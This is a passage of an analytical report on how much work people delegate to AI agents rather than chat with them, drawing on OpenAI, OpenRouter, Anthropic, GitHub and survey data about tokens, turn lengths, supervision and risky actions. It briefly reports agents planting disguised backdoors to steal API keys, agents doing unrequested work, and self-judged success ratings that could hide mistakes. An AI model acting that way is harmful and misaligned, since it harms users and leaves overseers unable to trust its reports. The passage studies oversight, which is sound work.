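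*Enterprise signals* reports large growth multiples for some groups. Weekly Codex users in legal roles, for example, increased 108-fold between February and the summer. Diario TI notes that OpenAI gives no absolute numbers for these groups and that small starting points may have inflated the multiples. The 1.9% share for the average legal user in June suggests that this happened.

The series also shows that people use the two products for different work. In a sample of more than 10 million messages, writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and running systems or agents made up nearly 75% of agentic messages. Among recruiters, 32% of agentic messages were for running systems and agents. Evidence about errors in drafted text doesn't cover this kind of work, and a recruiter may find it harder to spot a bad change to a system than a bad paragraph.

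### What OpenAI's shares leave out

The denominator in all these figures is ChatGPT plus Codex, excluding the API. When Codex had 3 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 650 trillion a month. That volume is too large to ignore, but it probably includes the text that models read, so it can't simply be added to a count of output tokens.

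Leaving out the API probably makes delegation look less common than it is across all use of OpenAI's models. Anthropic found that 77% of its own API traffic was automated in August 2025, and OpenAI's API customers include Cursor, which makes a coding tool with its own agents. But companies also build customer-service chatbots on the API, which would add to conversational use.

*Enterprise signals* counts only Codex tokens as agentic, although it also describes a newer product, ChatGPT Work, as agentic. If OpenAI keeps this definition and counts ChatGPT Work as part of ChatGPT, the published agentic share could fall even as people delegate more work.

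### What OpenRouter can see

OpenRouter's data complement OpenAI's because they cover models from many companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the platform, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter sells access to models rather than its own chat app or agent, so it has less reason than OpenAI to favor one product, but it still earns more when people use more tokens.

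The researchers could not see what people wrote. For each request, they had the time, the model, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the model called a tool. For subject matter, they relied on labels from a Google text classifier that OpenRouter had run on about 0.25% of prompts. These prompts came from customers who had agreed to this in exchange for a discount. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In a request from an agent, those characters often contain the product's standing instructions rather than the user's task, so the label may describe the software more than the task.

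Aubakirova and colleagues use the term "agentic inference" for models working through several steps with tools. They infer it from indirect signs, because records of this kind don't show whether a person delegated anything.

| Sign | Earlier | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens handled by reasoning models | negligible in early 2025 | over 50% |
| Average prompt | about 1,500 tokens | over 6,000 tokens |
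| Average reply | about 150 tokens | about 400 tokens |
| Programming's share of tokens | about 11% in early 2025 | over 50% |

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. The share of tokens from requests that ended in a tool call also rose during 2025. In the web version of the study, Aubakirova and colleagues add that a spike in May came largely from one big account, and they treat the spike as an anomaly. It is also a reason for caution about token counts in general, since a single customer visibly changed the figures for a global platform.

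Each of these signs can also appear without delegation. People can ask a reasoning model a trivia question, and such models' share of tokens rises whenever companies make them the default. A long prompt may come from a coding agent or from someone who pasted in a contract and wants to discuss it. The programming figures come closest to showing a change in what people do, but the study's consistent subject labels start only in May 2025, so the 11% for "early 2025" is less reliable.

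The study concludes that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop, but its evidence on length consists of averages, which don't support a claim about the median. Programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens of input, while the length of other requests has stayed fairly flat. If one request in five contained 20,000 tokens and the other four contained 2,500 each, the average would be 6,000, the same as OpenRouter observed, even though four in five requests were short. The data show that a growing part of the traffic, which uses a very large number of tokens, looks like agents at work, but they don't show what the typical request looks like.

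### Roleplay and the people behind the traffic

OpenRouter's conversational traffic also differs from that of ChatGPT or Claude. Roleplay, in which the model plays a character in a game or story, made up about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models appeal to roleplay users partly because they filter content less. Nearly 60% of roleplay tokens fell under role-playing games, and about 15% under adult content.

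Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, so roleplay on them came to roughly 17% of the platform's traffic. Proprietary models served 42% of roleplay tokens at the end of the period, which would put all roleplay at around 30% of the platform's traffic. This estimate is rough because most of the study's breakdowns exclude prompts that couldn't be categorised. Still, it shows that a platform can have a great deal of both coding by agents and conversation.

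The two kinds of traffic also run largely on different models. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Claude on OpenRouter, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models. A change in the platform's mix of uses is therefore partly a change in which models people use. A record of how DeepSeek's models behave in long fictional conversations would be weak evidence of how Claude behaves when editing code, even if agents and chatbots failed in the same ways.

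OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers and the users of apps that developers have built. More than half of the usage in the study came from outside the United States, and English accounted for about 83% of tokens. The data exclude most enterprise use and models that companies run on their own machines. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, estimates that the platform handles about 1% of the world's AI inference (running models to answer requests), according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. Trends in this 1% can be informative, but they may not hold for most ChatGPT users, who have never needed a service for switching between models.

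### The 2026 updates and the effect of caching

In 2026, OpenRouter began publishing a more direct measure. Every month, it reclassifies each API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) as agentic, human or mixed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* describes the label as a weighted score of seven signals, including how often the key's requests call tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly requests follow one another.

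On this measure, agentic keys overtook human keys on 6 February 2026. By 10 August, the seven-day averages were 7.3 trillion tokens for agentic keys and 1.4 trillion for human keys. By the last week of September, the ratio was about 7 to 1, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026). EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the agentic share of all traffic, including mixed keys, at 76% in October, up from 8% a year earlier.

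Tokens on human keys rose 2.8-fold between February and August, while those on agentic keys rose 14-fold. Conversation lost share only because agentic use grew faster. The amount of conversation on the platform, and with it the opportunity to observe conversational failures, was still growing.

The labels are also coarse, because all of a key's traffic gets the same label for the month and one key can serve an entire app. If a company adds an agent to its chatbot, the key's label might change from human to agentic, and the chatbot's conversations would then count as agentic too. Mixed keys grew 4.7-fold over the same period, and the true gap depends on how much of their traffic comes from agents.

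The more serious difficulty is that OpenRouter counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent sends its whole context again at every step, including its instructions, the files it has opened and everything it has done. The provider can keep most of this text in a *cache*, a store of text the model has already processed, and charge much less for reading it again. In September, cached text made up just under 90% of the tokens on agentic keys, and output, including reasoning, made up around 1%. On human keys, output was around 12%, and new prompt text made up the majority.

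The table uses these percentages to redo the comparison in other units. It sets the total for human keys at 100, takes the 7 to 1 ratio from late September, and leaves out mixed keys.

| Tokens counted | Agentic keys | Human keys | Agentic share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 700 | 100 | 88% |
| All except cached text | roughly 70–85 | 62–100 | roughly 40–60% |
| Output and reasoning only | about 7 | about 12 | about 37% |

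Human keys still produced more output tokens than agentic keys. This result is approximate because OpenRouter rounds its figures, and a small error in the 1% agentic output share would affect it considerably. However, that share would have to be about 1.7% for agentic keys to match human keys. The widely reported crossover in February was therefore measured in a unit that counts the same text again each time an agent takes a step.

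The rapid growth has the same weakness. Cached text rose from about 60% of agentic tokens in January to almost 90% in September, so the uncached share fell from about 40% to just over 10%. If the number of uncached tokens had stayed constant, the agentic total would still have grown about fourfold. Longer jobs probably caused part of the rise in caching, since an agent that runs for more steps rereads more text. Providers also improved their caching, which moves tokens into the cached category without adding to the total. The available figures don't separate the two causes.

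OpenAI's shares don't have this problem because they count only output. The OpenRouter figure closest to OpenAI's 64% for enterprise customers is the 37% in the last row, not the 76%. The 37% and the 64% still describe different people using different mixes of models, so the lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI's is wrong.

### From tokens to tasks

Companies log tokens for billing, so token counts are nearly complete and don't depend on a classifier to label what each conversation was about. They also capture long agent runs, which counts of users or messages miss.

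But the number of tokens per job depends on the model as well as the work. A model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens to get the same result. Assodigitale's *OpenRouter* (2026), an Italian news report, cautions that OpenRouter's traffic leans towards open-weight models, which tend to need more tokens than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. A company's token share can therefore rise because it has released a wordier model.

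Agents also use many more tokens per task than chat does, so their share of tokens overstates their share of tasks. The size of the overstatement depends on the ratio between the two. If *T* is the agents' share of output tokens, and an agent's task takes *r* times as many output tokens as a task in chat, the agents' share of tasks is

(*T* / *r*) ÷ (*T* / *r* + 1 − *T*).

OpenAI hasn't given a value for *r* alongside its shares. The table applies two invented values to the Codex figures.

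| Population | Share of output tokens | Share of tasks if *r* = 10 | Share of tasks if *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 16.5% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Organizations | 63.3% | 15% | 1.7% |
| OpenAI workers | 99.8% | 98% | 83% |

OpenAI's workers delegate most of their tasks under either assumption. For organizations, delegated work could account for most tokens but only a small minority of tasks. Counting tasks is also biased, because it gives a job that would take a person a full day the same weight as a request for a synonym.

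The share that matters for a safety record depends on the kind of failure. An agent can misunderstand its instructions once per task, so the share of tasks is the better guide to how often that happens. But it could delete the wrong file at any step, and output tokens track the number of steps more closely. If OpenAI published the typical number of output tokens per task for each product, its customers could convert one share into the other.

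## How long agents work and how closely people supervise them

Time is another measure of a delegated job's size. OpenAI and Anthropic have published data on how much work people hand to their coding agents, how long the agents run and how often a person steps in. The largest jobs grew quickly in the first half of 2026. But the typical turn with a coding agent still lasted under a minute that winter, so a record of agent use can contain many brief exchanges and very few long ones.

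### Jobs worth hours of human work

Johnston and colleagues used a language model to estimate how long each request sent to Codex would take an experienced person working without AI. The requests came from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The table gives the share of active users who sent at least one request of the stated size during the month.

| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 |
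|---|---|---|
| One hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

A user who sent 200 small requests and one large one counts the same as a user who sent only large ones, so the last row doesn't mean that a quarter of requests were for a day's work. The shares would also rise if people just sent more requests, since each one is another chance to cross the threshold.

A rough calculation can test whether heavier use explains the whole increase. Suppose that everyone sends *n* requests a month and that each has the same chance *p* of reaching a given size. The share of users who reach it at least once is then

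1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* stays constant, *n* has to grow about 2.8-fold to lift the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%. That growth would lift the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 6%. Heavier use alone therefore can't explain both rows, and day-long requests probably became more common relative to hour-long ones. The test is crude because some people use Codex far more than others, and because the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, which changed who was in the sample.

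The estimates measure how long a person would need to do what was requested, not how long Codex worked or whether it finished. A request to build a complete booking site counts as a day's work or more even if Codex stops after ten minutes with half the site missing. If Codex does finish, it may take much less time than a person would.

The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues infer that people delegate the largest task first and then ask for narrower refinements. A day-long job can therefore end in a series of small corrections that looks much like chat.

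### Parallel agents and running time

People who delegate a long job to an agent can run others while it works. In the week before 11 June 2026, 89.3% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least two agents at once at some point, and 28.6% ran five or more. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at once (63.9% of individuals and 67.4% of people in organizations), and most of the rest never ran more than two. These are weekly peaks, and an overlap of 30 seconds was enough to count, so even the OpenAI figures don't show that people ran several agents all day.

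On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, roughly equal to three agents running around the clock, and it had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April. A person who spent eight hours only watching could see about 11% of that work as it happened. Outside OpenAI, the median user still ran Codex only occasionally, while running time at the 99th percentile rose by about 25% in organizations and 50% among individuals.

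These hours can include some waiting. Johnston and colleagues remove gaps of more than 30 minutes between an agent's responses, because long gaps often mean the agent is paused or needs an answer from its user. They keep shorter gaps, which also include time the agent spends running tools. If an agent waits 20 minutes for someone to approve a command, those minutes may count as work.

People also have to type less to start a long job. Codex users can save instructions for a recurring task as a *skill*, which the agent can reuse. The share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. A one-line prompt may start a routine that a colleague wrote months ago, and the person who sends the prompt may not know every step of the routine.

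### Most turns are still short

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, varying between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns grew much more, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

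That near-doubling is the study's headline result, but it concerns one turn in a thousand, and some of the increase had disappeared by mid-February. Anthropic offers two plausible explanations for the decline. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so newcomers may have changed the distribution, and people may have moved from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

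The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that people were already giving Claude less freedom than it could handle. Turn length is an imperfect measure of that freedom, because turns can get shorter even when people delegate just as much. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and so does one that splits the work among several helper agents.

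This is consistent with the Codex figures. If each user adds one day-long request to a couple of hundred small ones, the share of users with a day-long request rises to 100%, but the median turn barely changes. The data also cover different periods, with the Claude Code series ending in February, before much of the growth in large Codex requests.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People can switch this off, and experienced users do so more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

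Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. A beginner checks every step in advance and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which usually requires someone to be following the work. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

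But the interruption rate is measured per turn. If experienced users' turns last nearly twice as long, interrupting 9% of them means no more interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns. About 91% of experienced users' turns still run without an interruption, and we can't tell from this whether the user was reading closely or had stepped away.

The comparison may also mix heavy users with ordinary ones. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, in which case the curve overstates how much an ordinary user's habits change.

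Agents initiate some of the supervision themselves by stopping to consult people. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for approval before acting in 11%. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the model recognizing that it is unsure, which it won't do if it has confidently misunderstood the task.

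### Who makes the decisions

Approvals and interruptions show when a person steps in, but not how much of the job the person still controls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

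On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), and left the rest to the agent. These percentages give every decision equal weight, whether it is choosing a file name or choosing to overwrite a database. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100.

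Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. It also did more for users with more expertise in the subject, which Claude rated from the transcript. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

The people who hand over the most per prompt are therefore often best placed to judge the result, which is somewhat reassuring, but they also have five times as much text to check. Among users rated intermediate or higher, 28% to 33% of sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures measure whether tasks were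 completed, not whether they were completed safely, but a record built on experts' sessions could still be too favorable for an agent used by a beginner.

The type of work also changed over the seven months. Repairs to broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Programmers can often test a repair before anyone else relies on it, but a mistake in a live system may affect customers immediately, and there is no test suite to catch a wrong figure in a report.

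### Risky and irreversible actions

Anthropic had to judge tool calls one at a time for customers' own agents, which reach Claude through the API. Claude rated the risk of 998,481 of these calls from 1 (an error has no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions and found the vast majority to be low-risk.

In one of the riskiest groups, with an average risk score of 6.0, agents planted disguised backdoors to steal API keys, though Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. More ordinary work also scored well above the minimum, with retrieving patients' medical records averaging 4.4 and deploying fixes to live web applications averaging 3.6.

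Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a long job contains many actions. If each action in a 100-action job independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of such jobs would include at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers' emails, and to be rare or absent in others, such as editing a private copy of some code.

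About 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Apparent human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. For instance, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages from people all day without any of them supervising it. The figures could also miss some involvement, since a customer may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

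### Anthropic's workforce as an extreme case

Anthropic's staff supervise agents on a scale that few other workplaces come close to. According to Wilmers and colleagues, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every human hour by August 2026. Financial Express's *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts the ratio in the company's research organizations at 19 to one.

Agents first overtook employees in March, but by a different count. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the study as combining autonomous and interactive agents for March. The August figure covers only interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, so including autonomous agents would raise the ratio above six to one.

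The ratio could be much lower if agent hours include time spent waiting for people, which is unclear from the study's key findings. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If agent hours include that time, six hours would contain only 1.2 hours of actual work, and the 19 hours in research only 3.8.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defines the 80% differently, as the share of session delays caused by waiting for people. Under that definition, the figure doesn't measure how much of a session is idle. The six-to-one ratio is therefore better evidence of how many agents employees keep open than of how much work those agents do.

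Employees are short of attention under either interpretation. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Building these tools, setting up agents and directing them together grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. A monitoring tool can check far more output than a person can, but it will mostly catch problems its builder anticipated.

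The autonomy study includes an earlier sign of the same change. Between August and December 2025, human interventions in Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been right to step in less, but Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, so a mistake that did not show in the transcript could have been counted as a success.

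Anthropic's figures, like those from inside OpenAI, come from a company that sells the product and whose staff know it unusually well, so they are a poor guide to what most offices do now. Anthropic is also preparing to list its shares.

### Long turns in a record of short ones

Long turns can take up a sizeable part of an agent's working time and still be rare in a sample of turns. Suppose turn lengths in Claude Code follow a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for durations in which most values are small and a few are very large. With a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes, about 2.5% of turns would last more than ten minutes, and those turns would account for about a quarter of Claude's working time. The real distribution may have a different shape, but a random sample of 10,000 turns would probably include only a few hundred long ones.

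Short turns are weak evidence about mistakes that take time to develop. An agent that misreads an instruction in its first minute can build on the error for the next half hour, whereas in a 45-second turn the user sees the result before much can follow from it. A low failure rate in short, closely watched sessions could therefore be accurate but still poorly predict the failure rate in long sessions that nobody watches closely.

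Several of these measures omit the least supervised work. Anthropic left non-interactive use out of its 400,000 sessions, although it describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and Johnston and colleagues exclude it from their running times. Neither measure includes, for example, the work of an agent that a company's script starts every night with nobody at the keyboard.

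## Surveys, public code and independent session data

Coding agents leave traces in public code that anyone can count, so outsiders can check the companies' own figures. The counts support the companies' reports that delegation has grown fast in software, but they can't show how far it has spread to other kinds of work.

### Agent traces in public code

A *repository* holds a project's files and their history, which consists of *commits*, or saved sets of changes. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, for signs of 63 coding agents. Some signs are files, such as CLAUDE.md, in which developers leave standing instructions for an agent. Others are in the commits, such as a line that Claude Code can add to name itself as co-author. The researchers checked about 400 each of the flagged files, commits and *pull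 requests* (proposed changes that others can review) and found very few outright errors.

The team has repeated the count several times. The October figure below comes from its *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and the April figures come from a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026).

| Date of count | Projects | Share with agent traces |
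|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Established projects | 15–19% |
| 21 February 2026 | Established projects | 22–29% |
| Early April 2026 | Established projects | 26–33% |
| Early April 2026 | Projects created since late August 2025 | 72–76% |

The lower figure in the February and April ranges counts projects with visible traces, and the higher one adds an estimate of hidden use. In February, only 61% of the projects with agent files or references to them also had visible agent commits. Robbes and colleagues assume that commit searches miss the same proportion of agent users among projects without such files. That assumption raises the 12,951 projects they found through commits alone to about 21,200. But developers on some projects with agent files may have set up an agent and never used it, in which case the true share is closer to the lower figure.

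Among established projects, the lower figure rose from 15% to 26% in under six months. This growth was fast, but slower than the fivefold growth in weekly Codex users in the first half of 2026. The measures also differ because a project counts as an adopter if it has at least one agent commit since January 2025, even if its developers then stopped using agents. The project series therefore records new adoption but almost no abandonment.

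The 72% for new projects is harder to interpret. To enter the sample, a project needed at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). A project only a few months old is more likely to reach 100 commits if an agent is writing some of them. If half of all new projects used agents, and those projects were three times as likely to meet the criteria, agents would appear in 75% of the sample. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. They also found that many of the new projects build tools for AI agents, and that one developer had created more new repositories with agent traces than Microsoft had.

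The share of projects with traces is also a poor measure of how much of the work agents do. Agents were visibly involved in more than a fifth of commits since adoption in 21% of established projects with agent files and 41% of new ones. In a different sample, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17.2% of all pull requests submitted in the second quarter of 2026. At least in public code, many more projects therefore seem to use agents than rely on them for most of the work.

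### What the traces miss

Developers can turn off an agent's signature or commit its work themselves, and Robbes and colleagues suspect that this is common in new projects. The median commit that appears entirely human adds 29 lines in new projects, compared with 10 in established ones. The researchers find it implausible that humans alone would produce such a large difference, and they attribute it to undetected agents. They may well be right, but developers also add whole features from scratch in young projects, while older projects need more small repairs. Comparing new projects with the first few months of projects that began before coding agents existed would help to separate the two explanations.

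The number of agent commits found in public code can depend heavily on the detection method. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined two methods and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 snapshot of an archive of more than 180 million repositories. Searching only for commits under the agent's own account found 28,154, or 3.3% of them. A researcher who switched from the narrow method to the combined one would see thirtyfold growth even if nobody had changed how they worked.

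Agents also differ in where they leave traces of their work. Codex created more pull requests than any other agent in the data that Khosravani and Mockus used for comparison, but it barely appears in commits. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, and counting only pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show its use. Agents that work through pull requests seem mostly to build features, while those that work through commits seem mostly to do maintenance. A study that uses only one kind of trace could therefore mistake a difference in how products record their work for a difference in what people delegate.

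Files have the opposite weakness, because they can show adoption without showing use. GitHub Copilot's instruction file appeared in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 snapshot, but the tool left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. These counts also exclude private company code, where much of the paid use that OpenAI measures takes place.

### Inside real coding sessions

Traces show that an agent took part, but not how closely anyone supervised it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected full session records from open-source developers who had agreed to log them publicly with a tool called Entire. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The dataset is far smaller than Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions, but outside researchers can download the transcripts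 and check the findings.

Some of the results are close to Anthropic's. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data, and the longest turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes. Agents averaged about nine tool calls per prompt, compared with around ten actions in Anthropic's data.

The two sources differ on whether Claude Code or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted in 4.5%. Different definitions could explain part of this. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, so a question Claude wrote at the end of its reply might not count. Still, their result is a reason not to rely too heavily on agents to ask for help.

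Besides interrupting the agent, users pushed back after another 45.7% of turns by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Interruptions and pushback together occurred in about half of all turns, and interruptions made up only about a tenth of that total. Anthropic's interruption rates therefore leave out most of the correcting that people do.

This doesn't mean agents fail half the time, because a correction can supply a detail the user forgot to mention, and a language model assigned the labels. The same researchers had a model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. But developers who abandon an agent's work entirely may never upload the session. If such sessions made up 20% of the true total and scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

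The corrections matter for a safety record because they contributed to these sessions' results. A good result from a session with ten corrections is weak evidence of how the same job would go without them.

The sessions also differ from the benchmarks that developers use to test coding agents. A typical benchmark gives the agent a complete description of a problem and checks whether its code passes a set of tests. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was to explain existing code or behavior (18.2% of prompts), while 12.1% of prompts asked for new code. Users revealed what they wanted over several turns, often with very exact demands about how the agent should do it. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, a project's introductory document, and it began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. A test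 that checks only the finished file could miss that kind of error.

Delegation within the dataset has grown. Baumann and colleagues use the term *vibe coding* for sessions in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code. These made up under 20% of sessions in February 2026 and have passed 50% in recent months. Newcomers to the dataset may account for some of the rise, since the number of repositories more than tripled between the April and September releases.

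Baumann and colleagues also report that vibe-coded commits introduce 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, nearly four times the rate of 0.12 for commits written by people alone. The overall rate is 0.13. If that figure pools all added lines, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of them, even though 41% of sessions were vibe-coded. Some of the other commits would then have to be very large, as when someone adds a data file or a copy of another project's code. Such additions could lower the human rate even if people don't write safer code.

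The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) depends less on that tool's users because it combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers saved with a different tool, SpecStory. Most of the added sessions took place in code editors rather than at the command line. The combined set still covers only people willing to publish their conversations with an agent.

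### Shopping, travel and office work

Public code can't show whether people increasingly use agents outside programming, as OpenAI claims. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew faster among non-developers than among developers, but people still use Codex mostly for software. Two studies of products from Perplexity, an AI search company, cover a more general audience. Both use company data and have an outside author. The 2025 paper has one author from Harvard and five from Perplexity.

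Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Personal use made up 55% of queries to the agent, professional use 30% and education 16%. The uses included shopping, travel and media as well as office work. This mix is very different from the one in Codex data, probably in large part because people open a browser for shopping and a coding agent for code. Evidence about coding agents would be of little help in assessing an agent that orders the wrong item with its user's money.

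In a second study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared Perplexity's conversational Search product with Computer, its more autonomous agent. They looked for pairs of sessions, one in each product, that began with nearly identical requests. They report that Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds, a difference of about 47 times for what looks like the same task.

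Matching sessions on the first request removes much of the difference in subject matter, but it doesn't account for differences in what people expected. Someone may repeat a request in Computer because Search gave too thin an answer, and want far more the second time. Yang and colleagues also report that requests to Computer in general more often combined several dependent subtasks and crossed occupational boundaries. If so, some tasks people bring to an agent will have no counterpart in older chat records. Perplexity sells both products and has an interest in showing that the newer one does more.

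### How many people delegate

Product data can't show what share of all people or workers delegate to AI, because they exclude non-users. They also cover only part of the world. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that research on usage concentrates on US-based platforms and offers little about Chinese ones.

A representative survey could fill the gap if its questions distinguished chat from delegated work. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey included a yes-or-no question about whether people use AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" at work, with ChatGPT and Midjourney among the examples. The answers can't separate the two kinds of use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses the survey to study generative AI, notes that it also misses AI in background processes that workers don't know about.

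Surveys of firms can have a similar problem. ZEW, a German economic research institute, gave companies a list of AI applications to tick, which *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reproduces in translation. One item is generative AI, "for example for producing text or computer code", which covers both chat apps and coding agents. Another is workflow automation, with invoice processing and customer-service chatbots as examples, so it combines delegated work with conversation. A second question covers how often respondents personally use AI, but not what they delegate to it.

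In an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which asked about agents separately, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them, up from 27% a year earlier. This fits the growth in OpenAI's business data, but the survey counts firms, and a company can expand its use of agents in one department while most of its staff only chat with AI or don't use it at all, so the 40% is consistent with OpenAI's finding that 17.3% of its users in organizations had used Codex in the previous month. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it isn't a disinterested source.

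Khosravani and Mockus cite a 2023 GitHub survey in which 92% of developers said they used AI coding tools, but caution that respondents may give the answer they think looks good. It would be more useful to describe the behavior without using the word "agent", for instance by asking people whether, in the past week, they had given an AI a task and left it to work for at least ten minutes. Asking a random sample of adults this question every few months would show how many people delegate, which neither token counts nor public code can do.

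## How fast the mix is moving

The published series differ widely on speed. Johnston and colleagues found that among engineers at organizations outside OpenAI, the average person's Codex share rose about fivefold between January and June 2026, to 26.8% of their output tokens. On Claude.ai, the automated share of conversations fell from 49% to 45% between August and November 2025. Anthropic (2026) found a sharp fall in automation on its API in February 2026. To compare these figures, we need a measure of growth that works equally well for small and large shares.

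### Why odds are better than percentage points

A rise from 1% to 6% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both five points. But to get from 1% to 6%, delegated use has to grow more than sixfold relative to conversation, while getting from 50% to 55% takes relative growth of only 22%. Percentage points hide that difference, and the *odds* show it. If *p* is the delegated share, the odds are

*p* / (1 − *p*),

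which is the amount of delegated use for each unit of conversational use. A share of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one unit of delegated use for every four of conversation.

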